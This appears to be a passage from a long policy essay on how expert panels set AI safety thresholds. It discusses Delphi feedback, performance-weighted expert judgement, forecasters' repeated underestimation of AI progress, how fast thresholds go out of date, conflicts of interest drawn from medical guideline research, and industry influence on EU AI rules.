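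Better evidence need not take decades to gather. A developer could plant 20 dangerous flaws in a copy of a model and ask an internal and an external team to look for them separately. If the internal team found 11 and the external team found nine, including five that the internal team missed, then adding the external team would raise the detection rate from 55 to 80 per cent. Repeating this with several models and randomly chosen teams would show how much external testing adds, at least for flaws that resemble the planted ones.

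### Whether repeated rounds make answers more accurate

Where there is little research to follow, organisers may hope that a panel whose members converge over repeated rounds is also getting closer to the truth. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that members converged in most of RAND's exercises.

To test whether the answers also became more accurate, RAND researchers asked groups general-knowledge questions with verifiable answers. In the main experiments, published in 1969, anonymous feedback improved the groups' estimates more often than it worsened them, while face-to-face discussion did the opposite.

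In a later experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave two groups 20 such questions and let them revise their answers. Telling members exactly where they stood in the group was no better than telling them the median and the middle half of the answers. Adding a relevant fact to those figures made the answers significantly more accurate and led people to change more of them. An AI panel would probably gain more from one new test result than from more detail about how its members' answers were distributed.

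Later studies mostly favour the Delphi method. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that Delphi groups beat statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are combined, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so an organiser with a well-run nominal group has little reason to switch. They also caution that the version of Delphi used in laboratory studies differs in important ways from the original, which makes the results hard to generalise.

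In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) of RAND called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted researchers to stop using it, except perhaps informally, until experiments had established its principles. Critics objected in particular that feedback may work by suggestion, with panel members seeing the majority view and moving towards it whether or not it is right.

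Suppose the true answer to a question is 5, and nine panel members answer 5, 15, 18, 20, 20, 22, 25, 25 and 30. After seeing the median, which is 20, everyone moves halfway towards it. The member who correctly answered 5 now answers 12.5. The range of answers shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, which could be mistaken for progress, although the median and the average are both still 20.

Feedback improves the panel's answer only if the members who are most wrong change their answers more than those who are nearly right. This is plausible when members can tell how much they know, since those who are guessing have less reason to stick to their answers. It is less likely when everyone has read the same misleading briefing.

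Organisers can still learn something about a panel's likely accuracy from the spread of its answers. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. The spread of a group's answers and its rating of its own knowledge were both more closely related to accuracy for short-range predictions than for factual questions from an almanac. Panels that forecast what AI will do next year should therefore publish both measures, preferably from the first round.

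### Weighting experts by their performance

An organiser can also give more weight to the experts who have proved most reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known way of doing this. Experts first answer test questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. They answer each question with a middle estimate and a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value.

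The organisers then calculate two scores. Calibration measures how well an expert's stated confidence matches the results. A well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent ranges should miss about one true value in ten, and the true values should fall above and below the middle estimates about equally often. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because experts can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges.

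Cooke's method multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores to get their weight, and can exclude anyone whose calibration score is too low. The example below has ten test questions and excludes experts with calibration scores under 0.05. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | True values outside the range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
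| A | 1 below, 1 above | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 57% |
| B | 2 below, 1 above | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 43% |
| C | 3 below, 3 above | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

For B, four of the other true values fell below the middle estimate and three fell above it. For A and C, the other true values split evenly above and below the middle estimate. C gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but six of the ten true values fell outside its ranges.

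Suppose the three experts estimate the chance that a new model will raise novices' success rate on a dangerous task by more than 20 percentage points. A says 10 per cent, B says 20 and C says 60. With equal weights the panel's answer is 30 per cent, and with Cooke's weights it is about 14.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. In each study, they set the weights using 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better on calibration alone. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a rare disaster might therefore prefer equal weights.

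Weighting experts by their performance also requires test questions that resemble the real one. There may be no such questions for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, since participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 persuasion tournament was unrelated to their views of long-term risk. Performance weights would be more useful for questions that a trial can answer within months, such as how much the next model will help novices.

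### What forecasters expected of AI

The record on AI is now long enough to show that experts tend to underestimate progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

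Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel also underestimated AI progress on at least one measure. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model scored 33 per cent.

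The table adds some of the forecasts that Todd scored. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems (panel's median expert, late 2025) | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
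| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These four failures are related. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would underestimate progress on several questions at once. The programming result also came from only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and one more or one fewer would have changed its score by nearly seven percentage points.

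Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, who forecast the results of five AI tests a year ahead. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, including FrontierMath (40 per cent expected, 40.7 actual). It was 7 points too high on a test of fixing software, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. An ordinary guideline panel would probably include few people like this.

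Even this group predicted consequences less accurately than test scores. It expected the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

The group also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. A single event with a 30 per cent chance is not very surprising, but the forecasters' written reasons show that many did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI notes that another study found superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this help. A panel that sets a threshold for help to non-experts has to make the same judgement.

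### How slowly the experts changed their minds

Forecasters whose predictions are often too low should raise them, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has done so a little. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Seventy-four per cent of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a point.

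This does not prove that the panel was stubborn, because a model can do better than expected on mathematics without changing anyone's view of society in 2040, and a point on this scale is a big step. The panel's short-term forecasts are a better test. In the same survey, it predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, the group that runs the test, published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model from Anthropic. Most of the increase that the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

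Experts' estimates of the risk of disaster seem to have moved even less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave similar or higher figures, though the definitions may differ. A low estimate of danger is less reassuring when it comes from people who have repeatedly been surprised by what AI can do, though they may have good reasons to judge danger separately from capability.

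### Thresholds that go out of date

Medical guidelines usually stay current for years. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency and estimated that one in ten would be out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8. Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 individual recommendations from Spanish guidelines and reported in 2014 that 8 per cent were out of date after one year and 22 per cent after four.

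Even in medicine, a recommendation can go out of date much sooner than average. Lima and colleagues describe a 2021 European guideline that did not recommend a class of diabetes drugs for one form of heart failure. Very soon after the panel's deadline for new evidence, trials showed with high certainty that the drugs kept such patients out of hospital, but the guideline's advice was still unchanged in February 2023.

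Nobody has measured the lifetimes of AI guidelines in the same way, but how soon models reach a fixed threshold depends heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose a panel requires extra safeguards once a model can complete tasks three times as long as today's best model can. Companies will reach that threshold in about 11 months if the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, or in just over six months if it doubles every four. A procedure as slow as the NIH conferences would produce its advice too late in either case.

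A threshold tied to harm should last longer. If a 20-point rise in novices' success at a dangerous task is unacceptable today, it will probably be unacceptable in three years. But the way the rise is measured can still go out of date. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI, and three successive models raise this to 25, 40 and 55 per cent. If testers compare each model with its predecessor, every increase is 15 points and no model is held back, although the third raises success 45 points above the rate without AI. The guideline should therefore specify the threshold, what each model is compared with, how long the test sessions last, and how skilled the testers must be at getting the most out of a model.

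A panel could also publish each threshold with the forecasts it depends on, and promise to meet again as soon as events overtake one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a public dashboard on which several language models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time, and it reports that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy. Such forecasts would help a panel respond faster, but superforecasters were among those who underestimated AI most. A measured result is a safer trigger than a forecast. A panel that had agreed in April 2026 to reconvene when a model passed three hours on METR's test would have had to do so on 8 May, three days before the institute's survey closed.

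## Conflicts of interest among panel members

A panel that meets again as soon as models pass a milestone can still get the answer wrong if some of its members gain from a particular answer. A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that creates a significant risk of improperly influencing a member's judgement. A member with a conflict may still judge fairly, but organisers have to act on the risk because they can rarely find out what that member would have said with nothing at stake.

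### Money, work and ideas

Financial interests are the easiest to recognise. An engineer who owns $2 million of shares in an AI company might sit on the panel that sets the threshold for novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task. A low threshold could delay the company's next model and cost the engineer money. An engineer with shares in a rival company might gain from that delay.

A professional interest comes from a member's work. The head of a firm that sells model testing would gain customers from a guideline that required outside testing, much as a surgeon gains patients from a guideline that favours surgery.

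An intellectual interest is an attachment to an idea. If a researcher has built a career on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a panel that ranks it below other safety methods lowers the value of that career. In medicine, *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) counts publications and success in winning grants among such interests. It describes these interests as appropriate in themselves but notes that they may conflict with the interests of patients.

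An institution's interests can also affect a panel member who receives no money personally. For example, a university group may depend on a grant from a foundation that campaigns for a pause in AI development. A panel member from that group earns the same salary whatever the panel recommends, but may worry that signing a statement against a pause would endanger the next grant. The body that convenes the panel can also have a conflict of interest, for example if AI companies pay it membership fees.

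Researchers disagree about whether intellectual interests should count as conflicts of interest. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that everyone has beliefs and training, so a rule that treats these as conflicts applies to everybody and distracts from financial conflicts. Norris and colleagues cite suggestions that intellectual interests may influence guideline authors far more than financial ones do. These positions are compatible because an intellectual interest can have a strong influence and still need a different remedy. An organiser can ask an engineer to sell shares but can't ask an interpretability researcher to stop believing in interpretability, so the organiser has to find another member who doubts it.

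### What conflicts do to medical recommendations

The best evidence comes from *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), which reviews 21 studies. The studies compared how often medical documents by authors with and without conflicts of interest recommended the drug or device under discussion. The table gives the results for financial conflicts.

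| Type of document | Number analysed | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means that favourable recommendations were 26 per cent more common in guidelines whose authors had conflicts. If 50 of every 100 guidelines without conflicted authors recommend a drug, about 63 of every 100 with conflicted authors would. The confidence interval around that 63 runs from about 47 to about 85, so the data are consistent with a large effect, no effect, or a slight effect in the other direction. If conflicts made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this big in roughly one such analysis in eight.

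The combined figure is more precise. Its interval runs from about 55 to 72 favourable documents in every 100, which excludes 50, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the reviewers had planned only the separate analyses and added the combined one later. Judging by the widths of the intervals, guidelines also supply less than a fifth of the combined figure's statistical weight, while committee reports and narrative reviews supply about four-fifths. The combined figure therefore supports the claim that financial conflicts go with favourable medical advice in general. The best available estimate for guidelines in particular is still 26 per cent, though it is shaky.

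Neither figure shows that the money caused the difference. Fifteen of the 21 studies had a risk of confounding, because the documents they compared could differ in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. Companies might hire more experts in fields where they have a promising new product. In the invented example below, guideline panels recommend a good drug 80 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 40 per cent of the time, and conflicts don't influence anyone.

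| | 100 guidelines with conflicts | 100 guidelines without |
|---|---|---|
| About the good drug | 75 | 25 |
| About the mediocre drug | 25 | 75 |
| Recommend the drug | 70 | 50 |

The relative risk is 1.4, higher than the real figure, even though every panel judged its drug on merit. A fairer study would compare panels that considered the same drug for the same patients at about the same time.

Hidden conflicts distort the comparison in the other direction. If half of the supposedly unconflicted guidelines had authors with undeclared company ties, the two groups would be too similar, and the study would underestimate any real effect.

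Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of non-financial interests. In that study of 12 breast cancer screening guidelines, those with radiologists among the authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) is compatible with no difference. The result fits the broader finding that clinicians favour the procedures they perform, but radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study can't separate the effect of belief from that of income.

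The review's Cochrane version, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts, and to read the others with caution. Although the evidence is uncertain, this advice is reasonable when readers have a choice of guidelines, which they often don't in AI safety.

Members' own impressions are a poor substitute for such studies. In a survey that Norris and colleagues describe, 7 per cent of guideline authors thought their company ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19 per cent thought such ties had influenced their colleagues. Both figures can be right, so the gap between them need not reflect self-deception. If 7 per cent of authors are influenced, someone with three co-authors has about a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

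AI panels may be more vulnerable to conflicts of interest than medical panels. Norris and colleagues suggest that authors' interests may matter most when a recommendation has little evidence behind it. Someone on a medical panel who wants to reject a drug supported by four large trials has to explain away those results, but there is usually no trial to contradict an AI panel member who wants a threshold of 30 percentage points instead of 15.

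### How much disclosure reveals

Most organisations start by asking panel members to declare their interests. Denmark is a good place to test whether members do so, because doctors there need official permission to take money from drug companies, and the authorities publish the names of those who have it. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) checked the people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines against this list.

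The 45 guidelines had 254 authors, of whom 135 (53 per cent) had a tie to a drug company within the previous three years, compared with about 8.5 per cent of Danish doctors in general. Forty-three of the guidelines had at least one author with a tie, and in eight, every author had a tie. Only three of the 135 had declared their ties, all in the same guideline.

Of these authors, 61 per cent worked for companies as consultants, advisers or employees, 57 per cent gave talks or taught for them, 48 per cent did research with them and 7 per cent owned shares in them. Many had more than one kind of tie. A disclosure form that covered only shares would have missed nearly all of these authors.

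The audit counted any company tie, even one to a firm whose drugs the guideline did not cover, so it may overstate the number of relevant conflicts. But the list drops a tie once it ends, and when the team searched further for 30 authors who seemed to have no conflicts, they found three who did. Bindslev and colleagues think Denmark may be unusually bad at disclosure, since disclosure is more common in American guidelines. None of the 14 medical societies had a manual that dealt with conflicts, so many authors may have disclosed nothing because nobody asked them to.

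Even organisations that ask members about conflicts may not act on the answers. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, studied 95 medical organisations behind 290 guidelines from 2012. Of the 60 that described their conflict policies in a survey, all but one required members to disclose financial conflicts, and 41 required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of those 41 had published a guideline whose own disclosures showed that most committee members had financial ties to companies.

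Some of the 25 may not have broken their rule, because they could have adopted it in the year or more between the guidelines' publication and the survey. But enforcement was generally weak, as only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for handling policy violations.

The organisations said even less about their own income. At least 63 per cent of the 95 organisations received money from drug or device companies, but only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed such a relationship. A reader could check every author's declaration without learning that the organisation publishing the guideline received industry money.

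Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove its influence and may make it worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about their incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned. A panel member who has declared shares in an AI company could likewise feel freer to argue in the company's favor.

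### The main rules

Two sets of rules for medical guideline panels go further than disclosure. The Institute of Medicine published the first in 2011, in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, published the second in 2015.

| | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring interests | In writing, before selection | On a standard form, with updates at each meeting; open to the public |
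| Shares and advisory boards | Members sell the shares and leave the boards | Organisers try to avoid members with direct financial conflicts |
| Members with conflicts | A minority at most | May join discussions that need their knowledge |
| Chair | No conflicts | No conflicts, or a co-chair without any leads the panel |
| Final decision | Conflicted minority may take part | Nobody with a direct financial conflict decides |

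Both sets of rules cover intellectual as well as financial interests. The 2015 rules also call for a separate committee to oversee them, so that a panel does not have to judge its own members.

Keeping conflicted members in the minority gives a panel only limited protection. Suppose nine members each propose a threshold for holding back a model. Five have no conflicts and propose rises of 10, 10, 15, 15 and 20 percentage points, with a median of 15. The other four own shares in AI companies and all propose 30, which raises the panel's median to 20. As long as conflicted members are a minority, the median must stay within the range of the other members' answers, but here it has moved to the top of that range. With five shareholders and four others, the median would be 30.

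The 2015 rule would exclude the four shareholders from the vote, which would restore the median to 15 unless they had already persuaded the others. Sixty per cent of the organisations in Campsall's survey are stricter, stating that members with conflicts do not deliberate, draft or vote on related recommendations.

There is some evidence that strict conflict-of-interest policies change what guidelines recommend. Campsall and colleagues listed 18 procedures that a policy could include, such as requiring a chair without conflicts or barring companies from reviewing drafts. With each additional procedure, an organisation's guidelines contained 9 per cent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 per cent more against them. If the pattern holds across the whole range, an organisation with five more procedures than another would make about 38 per cent fewer favourable recommendations.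 But the policies may not have caused these differences, because organisations that adopt more procedures may already be more sceptical of industry or work in fields with fewer new drugs.

### Whether exclusion removes knowledge

The usual objection to these rules is that the people with conflicts of interest also know the most. Companies hire advisers for their expertise, and a panel without such people may misread the data.

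Bindslev and colleagues call this argument flawed. They reply that joining a company's advisory board or giving talks for it serves no academic purpose, so experts can avoid such ties without losing any knowledge. They also think plenty of experts have no conflicts, and in their own audit 119 of the 254 authors had no registered tie. Finally, they argue that specialists bring their own preconceptions, so panels need more methodologists, who know how to judge evidence and rarely have a stake in the result.

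These replies are convincing for a heart specialist who is paid to give talks, because the specialist's expertise comes from treating patients. They are weaker for an engineer at an AI company, whose knowledge of unreleased models comes from a job that usually also includes a duty of confidentiality and company shares or options.

An engineer with a conflict of interest could still give evidence without voting, as specialists did at the NIH conferences. But the panel would need some members who can tell when a witness is leaving something out. Former employees who have sold their shares could do this, although many will hold strong views about their old employer.

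Like the heart specialist, a professor who advises an AI company for a fee could give up the fee and keep the expertise. Free computing power or early access to a model would be harder to give up because the research may depend on it, and the company can withdraw either. A declaration form copied from medicine would probably miss both. An AI panel's form should ask about them, and also about share options, pending job offers and agreements not to criticise a former employer.

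### How AI expert bodies handle conflicts

Nobody can repeat the Danish audit on an AI panel, because no public register lists AI researchers' ties to companies. In the best-known count of such ties, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could identify at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. That count covers AI academics in general, not safety researchers specifically.

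Counting panel members by employer understates their financial ties to companies. The Delphi study of AI risks, for example, found that 17 per cent of the participants who named a type of employer worked for companies, but it did not count how many professors had company grants or how many civil servants owned shares.

In their study's statement on competing interests, Saeri and colleagues report that the five members of the core team have none. They add that some of the experts on the panel "may hold positions" in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but they do not say how many. They argue that the risk is limited because the experts answered anonymously and the results appear only in aggregate.

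Anonymity protects experts from pressure by colleagues or employers, but it doesn't correct a bias that many experts share. If 17 of every 100 experts gave estimates 10 percentage points too low because of such a bias, the average would fall by 1.7 points whether or not their answers were anonymous. The team running the panel could keep the answers anonymous and still ask every expert about shares, grants and consulting, then publish separate averages for experts with and without these financial ties.

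The statement also shows how narrowly researchers tend to interpret competing interests. Peter Slattery, one of the five, led the earlier work that sorted AI risks into the 24 categories the experts rated. This gives him an intellectual interest, because a well-known study that uses the categories makes them more influential. The interest is mild and probably harmless, and the paper openly cites the earlier work, but the Institute of Medicine's rules would require members to declare such an interest.

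The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The design matters a good deal, though, because the answers depended heavily on how the severity scale defined a financial catastrophe, and the experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors. There is no sign that the bank asked for anything improper, but publishing its comments on the design would let readers check.

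The International AI Safety Report names its writers and advisers along with their affiliations. An affiliation shows who employs a person, but not who funds their research or what shares they own. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer kinds of AI with money from donors such as Open Philanthropy. LawZero's work will look more valuable if people believe that today's systems are dangerous. Bengio was warning about those dangers before LawZero existed, so he may have founded it because of his views, rather than formed his views because of it. Under the 2015 medical rules, an oversight committee would have to decide whether this was a relevant conflict for a chair, and if so appoint a co-chair without one. The risk of bias is smaller than it would be for a guideline, because the report recommends no policies and reviewers from companies can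 object to a draft.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its resolution requires the panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose potential conflicts. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so one company's staff can hold at most 5 per cent of the seats, a much tighter limit than the Institute of Medicine's minority rule. But the limit does not cover funding, so ten members at ten universities could all take grants from the same company or foundation. Readers would need to see the members' declarations to find that out.

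### The dispute over the EU's AI envoy

In June 2026 the European Commission had to defend an appointment against concerns about a conflict of interest. It had made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. He was to advise the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on how to get more European industries to use AI, and to write a report with recommendations. A single adviser, unlike a panel member, has no colleagues who can outvote him.

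In its 3 June announcement, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission said it needed Snabe's expertise, which was not available to the same extent among its own staff. The post was unpaid and would end in March 2027. The Commission said it had checked thoroughly for conflicts of interest beforehand, and that Snabe would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, a company that sells AI software to businesses.

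Four campaign groups asked von der Leyen to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), made these points about his interests:

| Organisation | Interest according to the letter | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chairs the supervisory board | Reportedly lobbied to remove AI in particular industries from the scope of the EU's AI Act |
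| C3.ai | Still owns shares worth over $4 million | Sells AI to industry |
| Bloom Energy | Sits on the board and owns its securities | Supplies power to data centres, which are part of the envoy's brief |
| Temasek, an investment fund | Sits on the board | Invests in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba |

The C3.ai entry shows why suspending a role may not be enough to remove a conflict of interest. Someone who steps back from a board no longer has to promote the company's interests at meetings, but their shares still gain value if more European factories buy its software. The Institute of Medicine's rules would require a guideline author in this position to sell the shares as well as leave the board.

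Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament objected too, asking the Commission to publish the envoy's declaration of interests and its own assessment of those interests, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. They also asked what safeguards would prevent one company from gaining undue influence. A Commission spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but declined to describe them, citing data protection, according to Cuomo (2026) in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special*. In August the Commission told lawmakers that it could not release documents from its assessment, again citing privacy, as Borak (2026) reports in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*.

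The spokesperson did say that the envoy would work only on innovation and have no part in legislation or regulation. This is a kind of recusal, and it would address the complaint about Siemens and the AI Act if innovation and regulation were separate. But the Commission's announcement had already linked them by asking him to help make innovation consistent with EU law. His first report, presented on 30 November, called for simpler rules and faster certification as well as more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

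This does not show that his interests shaped the report. Many people with no stake in Siemens also want simpler rules, and The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the report as a non-binding roadmap that followed consultations with industry and policymakers. But readers who wonder whether someone else would have made the same recommendations have no second report to compare it with. The Commission could have asked someone without such interests to write the report and called the Siemens chairman as a witness.

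The campaign groups received no answer to their letter. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply, according to a statement from one of the groups, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). In November the Ombudsman published a page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), on a wider complaint about whether the Commission followed its own rules on special advisers. The Ombudsman had already found in 2015 that the Commission failed to deal with concerns about conflicts of interest when it appointed the German politician Edmund Stoiber as a special adviser. Campaigners have also complained about the consultants the Commission hired to help with the Code of Practice.

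Privacy is a weak reason for keeping the whole assessment secret. The Danish list that Bindslev and colleagues used gave each doctor's name, the company and the type of tie, but no amounts of money. The Commission could publish the same details about its envoy, along with the subjects he has agreed not to advise on.

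## AI companies as participants in writing the rules

Disclosure rules help readers see interests that panel members might otherwise hide. They add little when a policy director attends a drafting workshop openly representing an AI company, because everyone there knows who pays the director and roughly what the company wants. The organiser mainly has to decide how much say to give the company.

AI companies know things about their own work that nobody else knows, and they have to carry out the rules. Suppose a code told developers to test the finished version of every model for six weeks before release. An engineer could point out that the company keeps adjusting its models until a few days before release, so the finished version doesn't exist early enough to be tested for that long. Drafters from universities might not know this. If the code is voluntary, companies also have to be willing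 to sign it.

But the rules will bind these same companies. When a company says "We can't run a six-week test," it may mean that the test is technically impossible, or that it would cost $2 million and lose the company a month's lead over a rival. Often only the company knows which, and it gains if the drafters believe the test is impossible. Even people who don't answer to shareholders tend to be harsher on criteria that others will use to judge them. Drafters can question a company's engineers without negotiating the wording of the rules with its lobbyists.

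Competition between companies can help drafters. If one developer says that a test is impossible but another already runs it, the drafters learn that it can be done. This works only if the companies haven't agreed on their answers beforehand.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models and further duties for providers of the most capable ones. The Act describes these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) explain in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods work equally well, which takes much more effort.

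In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts. The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, after the legal deadline of 2 May.

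As with the Singapore Consensus, the participants did not vote, and the chairs decided which comments to use. A participant could therefore change the text only by persuading the chairs or the officials who worked with them. The model providers had the best opportunity to do this, because the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs.

### Who could speak to the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, investigated the process in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and covers events up to the third draft.

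According to the campaigners, the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the campaigners that those organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on one another's. Officials normally considered the ten most popular, though sources said they sometimes avoided controversial questions. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments.

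The timetable also favoured organisations with large staffs. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, and comment deadlines were short. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process. They got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

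Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right by headcount, since the invited providers were probably fewer than one in ten of the organisations. But headcount matters most when people vote, and a company that can question a chair directly in a small workshop may have more influence than 50 organisations competing to get one question into the top ten.

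The Commission rejected the campaigners' account. Its spokesperson, quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, whom the campaigners interviewed, offered a better defence. He pointed out that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise that let civil society in while giving the providers direct access.

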